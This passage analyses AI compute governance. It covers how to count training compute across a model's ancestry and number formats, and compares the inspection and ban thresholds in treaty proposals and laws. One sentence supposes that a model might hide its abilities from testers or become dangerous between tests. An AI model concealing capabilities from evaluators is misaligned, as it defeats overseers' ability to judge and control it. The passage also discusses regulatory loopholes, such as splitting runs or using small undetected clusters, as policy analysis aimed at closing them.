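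The draft treaty gives the lowest figure for Z, less than a fiftieth of the whole graph, because it limits each training run separately. An inspector can check this figure from the records of one run. As with run E, the treaty's ban would prevent new runs as large as X, Y or T but would not apply to those three if they already existed.

The two figures for davidad arise because Z descends from X twice, once through Y's weights and once through T's data. His instruction to "recursively aggregate transitive inputs" fits either figure. A developer could list every computation in Z's history and add them up, which counts X once. The developer could also add the declared total for Y (3.2 × 10²⁵), the total behind the data (5.1 × 10²⁵) and Z's own 10²⁴, which counts X twice. With a limit of 6 × 10²⁵, Z exceeds the limit only if X is counted twice. The comment on the post in which earlier runs "count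 additively" describes a single line of descent, where this question does not arise.

Counting X's computation once is the better reading. The developer performed X's calculations only once, and deriving from X by two routes doesn't make Z twice as capable. Aguirre also defines the graph as a set of computations, and a set contains each member once. Counting every path would also inflate the total quickly. If a company uses each model both as the starting point for the next and as its teacher, the number of paths back to the first model doubles with every generation, so after ten generations the first model counts 1,024 times.

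Counting paths requires less information than counting each ancestor once. A developer who rents T from another company can add T's declared total without knowing that T came from X, but would need to know that the two histories overlap to count X only once. A regulator could accept the sum over paths as an upper bound and let developers reduce it by showing which ancestors they have counted more than once.

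### Recent web text

Most models learn from text collected from the web, and since 2021 that text has included a growing amount of model output.

A university group might train a small model with 10²² FLOP on recent web pages, some of which contain chatbot answers that people posted on forums. If those answers came from five chatbots that each took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and share no ancestors, the group's total, including the chatbots' training compute, would be about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50,000 times its own run. A company using the same pages for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would report 5.1 × 10²⁶. The company's run is a thousand times larger than the group's, but its total is only 2 per cent higher. A limit on such totals would therefore apply to either almost every run that uses recent web text or almost none.

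The totals for small runs would also rise even if the groups training them changed nothing. When a larger chatbot comes out and its answers spread across the web, its compute would count toward the next year's small runs. Those groups could not calculate the correct total, because companies often keep the compute used for their best models secret.

This result would defeat davidad's purpose, and he probably did not intend it. The two cases he names, base models and models that generate training data, sound like inputs that a developer has chosen. But he worded the rule to cover all computations, and "may have been used to generate some of the training data" describes a forum post as well as T.

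### Training code that a model wrote

Programmers now use AI models to write software, including the software that runs training. A coding model belongs to a run's causal history if a different suggestion from it would have changed the training program and so the finished weights. Thousands of developers use the same free software libraries, so one model-written correction in a popular library would add that model to the causal history of all their later runs.

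Aguirre's cut-off removes the coding model from the count if a programmer substantially rewrote its code, but not if the programmer only read and accepted it. The Commission excludes compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans. This exclusion fits a researcher who asks a model for advice and then designs the run herself, but it does not obviously fit an AI agent that writes the program and starts it. The Commission does not list code among its examples of what to count, nor does it clearly exempt it.

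davidad's safe harbour sits oddly with his main rule here. Its conditions apply to the numbers in the compute graph, not to the program that lays the graph out. A run could start from noise and old documents and so qualify, even if last year's most capable model had written every line of the code.

Counting the compute used to train the models that write a run's code would affect the largest developers least. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If a company trains one model a year, uses four times as much compute for each as for the last, and has each write the code for its successor, all the earlier models together add at most a third to the newest model's total. If a student runs a 10²⁰ FLOP experiment with code from a 10²⁶ FLOP model, the experiment's total rises by a factor of a million. The extra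 work and restrictions would fall on people whose runs are nowhere near dangerous.

Leaving out the code also has a drawback. An AI agent that finds a much better training method has contributed more to the next model than many teachers do, but a count of weights and data will not include that contribution. The resulting model will be more capable than its size suggests. A regulator could respond by lowering the thresholds, as davidad proposed for discoveries about efficiency, without trying to assign the agent's compute to particular runs.

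### Old data that a new model picked

A developer can also bring in later computation through its choice of old material. Suppose it has a large archive from before September 2021 and uses a recent model to grade every page for usefulness. It keeps the highest-graded tenth, shuffles the pages and trains a new network on them from random starting values. The run meets the safe harbour's conditions because every page is old and the order is random, but the choice of pages reflects what the recent model learned.

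The grading model would count under davidad's main rule, since different grades would have led to different training data, but under the safe harbour the developer doesn't have to count it. In the EU, a grading model looks like an auxiliary model, so the developer could leave its training out of the count.

Grading passes on less than teaching does, because the grader can only select from text written before 2021. It can still improve the data considerably, and Cohere named data quality as one thing a compute count overlooks. One fix would be to require the selection method to be as old as the data. A developer could then filter pages with a model from 2021 or with simple published rules, such as removing duplicates, but would have to count any newer method.

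### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to set a minimum share below which an input doesn't count. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers need not track minor operations in detail if these total less than 20 per cent of training compute. They chose that figure because two standard ways of estimating the same run's compute still disagree by nearly that much after averaging, so the error would outweigh any precision gained from finer tracking. In the Commission's total for Z, everything except X comes to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12 per cent, so the developer could skip the details. T's further training is 37 per cent of the full graph, so it would have to be counted under davidad's rule.

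A minimum share of compute does not solve the problem of web text, however. The five chatbots account for nearly all of the university group's total, so they are far above any minimum. The minimum would have to be a share of the data instead, so that a model counts only if it wrote more than, say, 1 per cent of the training text. That is reasonable for the first large training run but risky for fine-tuning, where a little data can improve a model substantially. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 per cent on a test of school mathematics after fine-tuning on good synthetic data. The extra compute was about 2 per cent of that used in the original training.

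Another possibility is to count only part of an ancestor's compute, in proportion to the share of the training text it wrote. If 1 per cent of the text came from a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would add 10²⁴ FLOP. This avoids a sudden jump at the minimum share, but the university group would still report a hundred times its own compute. The developer also has to know which text to measure the share against. T wrote all the data for Z's last fine-tuning run but only a small part of all the text behind Z, so the developer would add all of T's further training under the first measure and almost none under the second. Nobody has shown that a model's influence is proportional to the amount of text it contributes, and a few thousand worked solutions may pass on more ability than a million forum posts.

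A cut-off avoids these calculations. The Commission leaves out the generation of public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data, which solves the university group's problem. But this exemption also gives developers a reason to publish their synthetic data and then train on it. Z's developer would reduce its counted compute by only 10²⁴ FLOP, and would be giving its data to competitors. For a system like AlphaGo Zero, where nearly all the compute goes into producing the training material, the exemption could remove most of the compute from the count. A regulator could limit the exemption to data published by someone unconnected with the developer.

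Erben and colleagues exclude the computation used to produce data that other developers could reuse. They count an operation if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. One of their examples is Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. During its post-training, several models wrote answers, another model graded them, and Tülu learned from pairs of better and worse answers. They exclude the answers and grades as reusable data, but count the calculations that depend on Tülu itself. They also count AlphaGo Zero's games, because these were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them. T's practice data would presumably not count towards Z, which would bring Z's total to 3.3 × 10²⁵.

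They compare reused data to ordinary datasets, whose cost nobody counts toward each model that uses them. The comparison makes sense if the purpose is to share out costs, but it is hard to see why reuse should matter for a rule about danger. Z learns just as much from T's data whether or not the developer later gives it to twenty other models.

The practical arguments for leaving synthetic data out of the count are stronger. They reflect industry's concerns, since the study drew partly on informal conversations with company employees. Companies may keep less formal records of compute than a regulator would need, and tracking many small operations would raise their costs. They also want a stable definition, because a company may plan a model to stay below a threshold and then find before release that a technique it used now counts. Synthetic data makes both problems worse, because a company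 may build up a dataset over years, with several models and for changing purposes.

The objection is weaker for large, deliberate projects. A developer that has its own model write 2.5 trillion tokens has to reserve chips for the job, and it can estimate the compute from the model's size and the number of tokens. Compute is harder to estimate for old datasets, and for teacher models owned by another company, whose size and history the customer can't see. A public register could help with those teachers if each company declared a model's graph total and ancestors once, and customers looked up the figures. The regulator could assign unregistered models a high default total, which would give customers a reason to press their suppliers for the real number.

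A workable version of davidad's rule would probably count all the computation behind inherited weights, plus the computation used to train and run any model that a developer deliberately used to write or select a substantial part of its data. It would leave out stray chatbot text on the web and routine help with code. Z's total would stay at 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the university group's would return to 10²² FLOP. However, inspectors would have to judge a developer's intent, and a developer could collect web pages that it knew were full of a particular model's answers. The September 2021 cutoff requires no such judgement, but each year it excludes more of the data that people want to use.

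## Converting the computations into one number

Once a developer knows which computations count, it has to assign each one a number and add the numbers up. Developers usually estimate the size of a run from the model's design or the hardware.

### Two estimates of the same run

The estimate from the model uses a rule of thumb: six operations per parameter for each token. When a network processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

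Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. The formula for these models should count only the active parameters, which are those used to process a single token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would make the estimate 18 times too high.

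The formula also leaves out most of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with text length. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of that model's training used very long texts. A model trained mainly on such texts would need the detailed calculation.

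The estimate from the hardware needs no knowledge of the model's design.

Training FLOP ≈ chips × time × peak rate per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. It is typically 20 to 60 per cent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent, 10,000 H100 chips would perform 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 26 days.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 (± 0.68), and in an older comparison they cite, the difference was at most a factor of two. The methods disagree partly because developers sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. Chip logs can include this repeated work, but the formula based on parameters excludes it, and the European Commission lets providers leave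 it out.

Erben and colleagues suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is closer to the lower one than an ordinary average is. If the model-based estimate is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hardware-based estimate is 1.26 × 10²⁵, the harmonic mean is 1.05 × 10²⁵. With a limit at 10²⁵, the two estimates would fall on opposite sides, so whether the rule applied would depend on the method used.

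The Commission accepts any method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler don't think the exact method is critical, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of a factor of 1.4 equals three months of growth, but it matters more under a ban.

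### Number formats and standard FLOP

Both formulas count operations without regard to the format in which the numbers are stored. FP64, FP32, FP16 and FP8 are floating-point formats with 64, 32, 16 and 8 bits, and BF16 is a 16-bit variant that covers a wider range of values than FP16 but with less precision. One common 4-bit format can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so software has to scale the numbers to fit and round them.

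Shorter number formats save memory and time. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the GB200 chip's peak rate of operations is twice as high in 8-bit formats as in BF16, and four times as high in 4-bit formats. But rounding introduces errors, so a model may learn less from each operation. In a raw count of operations, multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts the same as multiplying two 64-bit numbers.

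davidad's remedy is a unit he calls the standard FLOP, with FP8 as the reference. He offered these weights as an example and called them negotiable.

| Format of the multiplication | Standard FLOP |
|---|---|
| NF4 | 0.7 |
| FP8 | 1.0 |
| FP16 | 1.2 |
| FP32 | 1.3 |
| FP64 | 1.33 |

The weights rise much more slowly than the number of bits. An FP64 number has 16 times as many bits as an NF4 number, but an FP64 multiplication counts for only 1.9 times as much as an NF4 one. This makes sense if extra precision soon stops helping a model learn.

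davidad's list includes NF4, a 4-bit format whose 16 possible values suit numbers that follow a bell curve. Developers mainly use it to store weights compactly during fine-tuning. The software converts the weights back to a 16-bit format before multiplying, so under a literal reading these multiplications would count as FP16. The list omits the 4-bit formats in which chips now multiply directly, such as NVIDIA's NVFP4.

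### Setting the weights by experiment

davidad wanted evidence to determine the weights, such as comparisons between training runs that differ only in number format. The comparison would use perplexity, a measure that rises and falls with loss.

To convert a gap in loss into a weight, the regulator must work out how much 16-bit compute would have produced the same loss as the low-precision run. If a 4-bit run reaches the same loss as a 16-bit run that used 60 per cent as many operations, a 4-bit operation should count for 0.6 of a 16-bit one.

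The answer depends heavily on the scaling law used for the conversion. OpenAI researchers published a widely used law in 2020, and DeepMind published another in 2022 that includes a floor below which loss cannot fall. Near that floor, even a small improvement takes a lot of compute. For the example run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the two laws give these weights relative to the more precise format:

| Increase in loss from the shorter format | Weight by the 2020 law | Weight by the 2022 law |
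|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 1.0% | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 1.5% | 0.74 | 0.35 |

These figures are rough, because both laws came from smaller models and different data, but they show that even a 1 per cent difference in loss may correspond to half the compute.

For FP8 against FP16, davidad's weights imply a ratio of 0.83. This ratio would be right if FP8 raised the loss by about 0.9 per cent under the 2020 law, or a quarter of a per cent under the 2022 law. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) calls FP8 training "now well established", which suggests that the penalty is small but does not establish whether it is as small as either figure. Erben and colleagues consider the differences marginal and advise regulators to count all formats equally.

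### Evidence from 4-bit training

4-bit training matters more for the weights, because the penalty is larger and developers have only recently made it work at scale. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and compared it with an FP8 version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 per cent higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5 per cent higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the FP8 model scored 62.62 per cent. The 4-bit model did somewhat worse at coding, which NVIDIA suspects may be noise in the tests.

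*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) uses BF16 as the baseline and reports a gap below 1 per cent for a smaller model and below 0.6 per cent for a larger one. According to the table above, a gap of 0.6 per cent gives a weight of at least 0.64 relative to 16-bit training, or 0.77 standard FLOP. davidad's 0.7 is therefore plausible, though perhaps a little low for the best current methods.

One weight cannot describe every 4-bit run, because the result depends on the recipe, meaning how values are scaled and rounded and which layers stay in a longer format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares ten recipes on a model with 8 billion parameters. Their final losses were between 0.87 and 6.53 per cent above BF16. Recipes also improve. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), adding one technique cut the gap from 0.939 to 0.588 per cent. A regulator should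 probably base the weight on the best known recipe, because an average one would undercount the computations of the most skilled developers.

Most "4-bit" runs also mix formats. NVIDIA found that training failed when every linear layer (the layers that do most of the multiplying) used 4 bits, so it kept 16 per cent of them in BF16. If all these layers performed the same number of operations, davidad's weights would give an average of 0.78 standard FLOP per operation instead of 0.7. The developer would have to record each layer's format to calculate this average.

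Researchers disagree about whether the weight can stay the same as runs grow. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner et al., 2024) proposes that training in a shorter format is like training a model with fewer parameters. *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) gives each format an "effective parameter multiplier" and assumes that it does not depend on model size or the amount of data. This is close to davidad's idea. With a multiplier of 0.7, a model with 100 billion parameters would perform like one with 70 billion, and the parameter-based formula would give 0.7 times the compute.

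*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha et al., 2026) argues that part of the penalty remains however large the model or dataset. Its example is a single weight whose best value is 0.25 but which the computer has to round to a whole number. During training, the rounded weight keeps cycling through 1, 0, 0, 0 and never settles at 0, the better of the two values. In larger runs, this fixed error is larger relative to the remaining room for improvement, so each 4-bit operation should count for less.

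Their largest experiments used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fifty-thousandth of the EU's limit, so the prediction is a long extrapolation. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes a mixture-of-experts model with 124 billion parameters and a separate series of smaller models. In that series, the gap shrank as compute grew but did not disappear. The gap in Nemotron 3 was also smaller for the larger model. These results are compatible with a constant weight. Each doubling of compute improves the loss by less than the last, so the gap should shrink even if the weight stays the same.

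*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared recipes for training an 8-billion-parameter model on up to a trillion tokens and found that their ranking changed early in training. Short runs could reveal serious instability but not whether a recipe would stay accurate at scale. A convincing version of davidad's test would therefore need pairs of long runs, and at the sizes a regulator cares about, those runs might themselves require inspection.

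### The same run in different units

The Commission avoids the problem by counting every operation equally, whatever its format. Scher and colleagues use the raw count or the equivalent number of FP16 operations, whichever is higher. They don't explain how to convert between formats, but any sensible conversion would count an operation in a shorter format as no more than one FP16 operation. Their rule therefore gives the raw count for FP16 and shorter formats, so using fewer bits doesn't lower a run's total. An FP32 run would have a total above its raw count.

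Another option is to multiply the number of operations by their length in bits. Scher and colleagues use a measure like this for chips, called Total Processing Performance, which also appears in US export controls. It multiplies trillions of operations per second by bit length, so an H100, at 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. For a training run, one would use the total number of operations instead of the number per second.

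The table applies each unit to the model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Except where stated, the figures assume that all the model's operations use one format. 4-bit operations are weighted using davidad's value for NF4.

| Unit | FP16 | FP8 | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count (European Commission; Scher and colleagues) | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Standard FLOP, all operations | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
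| Standard FLOP, multiplications only | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Standard FLOP, with additions in FP32 | 1.13 × 10²⁵ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations × bits | 1.44 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

The rule has to specify how to treat additions, because that choice matters more than the difference between FP8 and FP16. If the weights apply to all operations, the FP16 run exceeds a limit of 10²⁵ standard FLOP and the FP8 run does not. But davidad gave weights only for multiplications. About half of the operations in training are additions, so leaving them out roughly halves the total and puts both runs well below the limit. A third option is to weight each addition by its own format. NVIDIA's chips add up partial results in a longer format and produce the final sum in FP32, even when they multiply in 8 or 4 bits. If every addition counts as FP32, both runs exceed the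 limit.

Counting only multiplications would also create a loophole. In BitNet, a design with 1-bit weights, additions replace most of the multiplications. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with 1-bit weights and activations (the numbers passed between layers), so such designs are at least possible. Erben and colleagues advise counting the operations that BitNet performs, but they base their suggested figure of 0.16 per parameter and token, instead of six, on energy use. Energy is a poor guide here because an addition helps the model learn even if it uses less energy than a multiplication.

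Multiplying by bits discounts short formats too heavily, which is the opposite of the raw count's weakness. The example run's total halves when the developer moves from FP16 to FP8, although the resulting model may be almost as capable. On a chip that is twice as fast in FP8, an hour at full speed gives the same bit-weighted total in either format, because in FP8 the developer performs twice as many operations with half as many bits. In standard FLOP, the hour's total is 1.67 times as large in FP8 as in FP16 (2.0 units against 1.2). The bit-weighted measure mainly tracks how much chip time a developer used, while davidad's measure is meant to track how much the model could have learned.

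Even as a measure of chip time, the bit-weighted total depends on the hardware. NVIDIA's GB300 chip is six times as fast in 4-bit formats as in BF16, so an hour of 4-bit work gives 1.5 times the total of an hour of BF16 work.

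## Setting the two levels

Once developers can express a run's size as one number, governments have to decide the size above which a run must be inspected and the larger size above which it is prohibited. davidad specified neither. The plans that propose values differ by up to a factor of ten thousand on the inspection threshold and a thousand on the prohibition threshold, mostly because the plans set their limits for different purposes.

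### What each level has to do

The lower level should be low enough that governments can be confident a run just below it is harmless even if nobody is watching. People have already used models of most sizes below the largest, which gives governments some evidence for where to set it. If the level is too low, however, inspectors will have to attend thousands of harmless runs and may give a dangerous one too little attention.

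The upper level should stop runs that inspection could not make safe. A model might become dangerous between tests or hide its abilities from the testers, or inspectors might notice the danger too late to contain it. The right upper level therefore depends on how good the inspectors are as well as how dangerous large models are. It is also harder to choose from experience, at least if it lies above the largest existing model.

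The gap between the levels determines how much development goes ahead under supervision. If the upper level is twice the lower one, the plan is close to a simple ban, and counting errors become serious because two good-faith estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of 1.4 or more. With a thousandfold gap, the ban may affect nobody for years, and safety depends on the inspectors. At the recent growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs would cross a tenfold gap in about a year and a half and a hundredfold gap in about three years. Inspectors would have that long to learn how to supervise such runs before the ban applied.

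### The numbers in the proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four plans. Its figures for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues match the treaty's text, but two of the other entries need qualifying.

Aguirre's plan has been cited as regulating AI runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. In his example of how a government could apply the plan, a developer whose run crosses that level only has to register it in a national database. Stricter duties before training depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent the system is. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve the developer's safety plan in advance.

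They also list Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, as proposing a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP. That paper proposes a way to halt runs above a limit, but it mentions 10²⁵ as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, with "higher scrutiny" for runs that cross it. The number is probably an example rather than a recommendation.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that *A Narrow Path* sets a licensing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a ban at 10²⁷. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote it, had earlier recommended a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in *Taking control* (2023), with an exception for a single international laboratory. If Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is right, his preferred threshold for a ban rose a thousandfold within two years.

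*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several more plans. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would bar everyone, including that laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another draft, by Miotti and Akash Wasil, would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP.

| Plan | Lower level, in FLOP | What happens above it | Ban, in FLOP |
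|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of existing models |
| Miotti | No number | The developer must show that the system is safe | 10²⁴, except in one international laboratory |
| Bilge, as Scholefield and colleagues report | 10²³ | Only a joint laboratory may train | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | | 10²⁵, according to Koopmanschap and Barten |
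| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | Registration | 10²⁷ |
| *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten report | 10²⁵ | Licensing | 10²⁷ |

### Bans below and above existing models

Scher and colleagues deliberately set their ban below the size of models already in use. They expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe with current methods, but want a buffer because methods improve. By their estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about a year and a half, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The buffer would not last long on its own, so they would also restrict research into better methods.

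Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 led the United States and Russia to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. The AI agreement would require less, because no one would have to delete a model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using these models but can stop large modifications, and the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to do that.

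Aguirre estimated that the leading models of early 2025 had taken about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so his cap was ten to a hundred times higher. Developers would lose little at first, which might make them more willing to accept the cap, but the public would have to accept models much larger than any that existed when he wrote. Most of the thousandfold difference between the two caps comes from their aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop the growth of AI capabilities, while Aguirre wants to allow supervised growth and stop it short of superintelligence.

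Miotti's 2023 figure of 10²⁴ FLOP was closer to a halt on frontier development. He described it as roughly the size of ChatGPT and noted that most AI development needs far less. He also cited GPT-4's exam results and predictions that human-level AI might arrive within a few years. These points favor a low limit, but they would support 10²³ or 10²⁵ about as well.

The next table shows how two of the plans would treat a new run the same size as a known model. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues, those for Gemma 7B and GPT-4 from *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), and the one for Gemini Ultra from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The figure for xAI's Grok 4 is an estimate by Epoch AI.

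| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 2.5 × 10²³ | Monitored | Below both levels |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Below both levels |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Below both levels |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Registered |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Registered |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Forbidden | Registered |

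Most of these are outside estimates, and they cover a model's own training, not its full compute graph.

No public compute estimate seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. If the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year after Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, they would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, twice Aguirre's cap. But OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, so this extrapolation could be far off. If it is roughly right, Aguirre's proposed ban would now stop the largest developers, though it left them plenty of room when it was proposed.

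### Low limits and small clusters

Scher and colleagues also considered hardware when setting the lower level in their plan. They would require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. They say 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² FLOP.

That is correct if the chips use 8-bit numbers and achieve 50 per cent of their peak rate. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. The calculation uses the fact that an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones.

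16 chips × 2 × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes 7.3 days. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, it would take about 18 days. Even at the faster rate, the chips would need two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. An owner of unmonitored chips could therefore pass the lower level without permission, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

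Larger clusters are harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot facilities with about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts and need large cooling plants. A facility with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, the container would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, while the 10,000-chip facility would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷. Governments could enforce a ban at 10²⁷ largely by looking for very large buildings. To enforce a ban at 10²⁴, they would have to find the chips themselves through sales records, informants and inspections, as the draft treaty proposes. A lower threshold offers more protection in theory, but more people would have the means to break the ban in secret.

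### Levels in law

EU law uses two levels. The Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language or turn text into images or video. The AI Act sets the second level, for systemic risk, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of models above the first level must document them, and providers of models above the second must also assess and reduce serious risks.

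In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a level of 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* explains that companies training models above this level had to notify the government, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, and secure its weights. The order set a lower level, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Kumar and Manning mention that the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule from the end of Biden's term, also used 10²⁶. The Trump administration dropped that rule too.

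Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, have kept the 10²⁶ threshold. SB 53 counts compute from the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, so its total includes part of a model's ancestry. Of the models in the table above, only Grok 4 exceeds 10²⁶, while GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

All these levels resemble davidad's lower threshold but carry lighter duties, since none of the laws requires an inspector on site during training. None of them bans a run because of its size, and neither did SB 1047, which also used 10²⁶ before Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. No other bill appears to contain such a ban, so the upper tier seems to exist only in draft treaties and policy proposals.

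### How many models would cross each level

Inspectors can cope with the lower level only if few enough runs exceed it. Kumar and Manning forecast how many publicly released models would exceed each of several levels. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, with 30 to 40 per cent going to training released models. They divided that training compute between large and small models as developers had from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

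The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models by the end of each year, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Training compute | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

For comparison, about 30 models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10²⁶.

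An inspectorate would care more about the number of new models than about the total. The median total above 10²⁵ FLOP rises by 48 in 2028, or nearly one a week. If each run lasted three months, about 12 would be under way at any time. A specialised agency could probably handle that, although there would be about twice as many at the top of the range.

The true workload would be larger, because the forecast leaves out models that companies train but never release, as well as modified versions of released ones. It also relies on a database of notable models, which misses many small ones, so it is of little use for a lower level of 10²². Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within its predicted ranges. But they had built the method using data from those same years, so the test is only limited support for it.

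The counting method could change the workload much more. Because davidad counts ancestry, every fine-tuning run on a base model above the lower level would need an inspector. If a small company used 10²⁰ FLOP to adapt gpt-oss-120B to its own documents, Scher and colleagues would let it proceed without permission, because the run is a hundred times smaller than their lower level. If a government combined their numbers with davidad's method, the total would include the base model's training and come to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the run would be forbidden.

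Governments can't copy the levels from a plan that limits single runs into one that limits whole graphs. The latter would need higher levels or an exemption for runs that add very little compute. An exemption would reopen a small loophole unless the law added exempt runs together, because a developer could split a large modification into many of them.

### The charge that any number is arbitrary

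*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the 10²⁶ in Biden's order "an arbitrary FLOPs threshold". Any limit on something that varies continuously is arbitrary in one sense. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one of 9 × 10²⁵, and legislators probably like powers of ten because they are easy to remember. Scher and colleagues answer that treaties often use numerical caps because vaguer wording leads to disputes over meaning. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the limit did not depend on anything special happening just above that yield.

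A number that has no connection with danger is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues admit that their figures should be treated "only as guesses", but they have some support for the lower one. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that level by accident. A government could defend setting the lower level at 10²⁵ based on the number of runs its inspectors can attend.

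The upper level has much less evidence behind it, since nobody knows at what size inspectors would lose control. The choice depends mainly on how someone weighs a possible catastrophe against the benefits lost under a ban. Governments should present it as a judgement about acceptable risk rather than imply that someone has measured a danger point.

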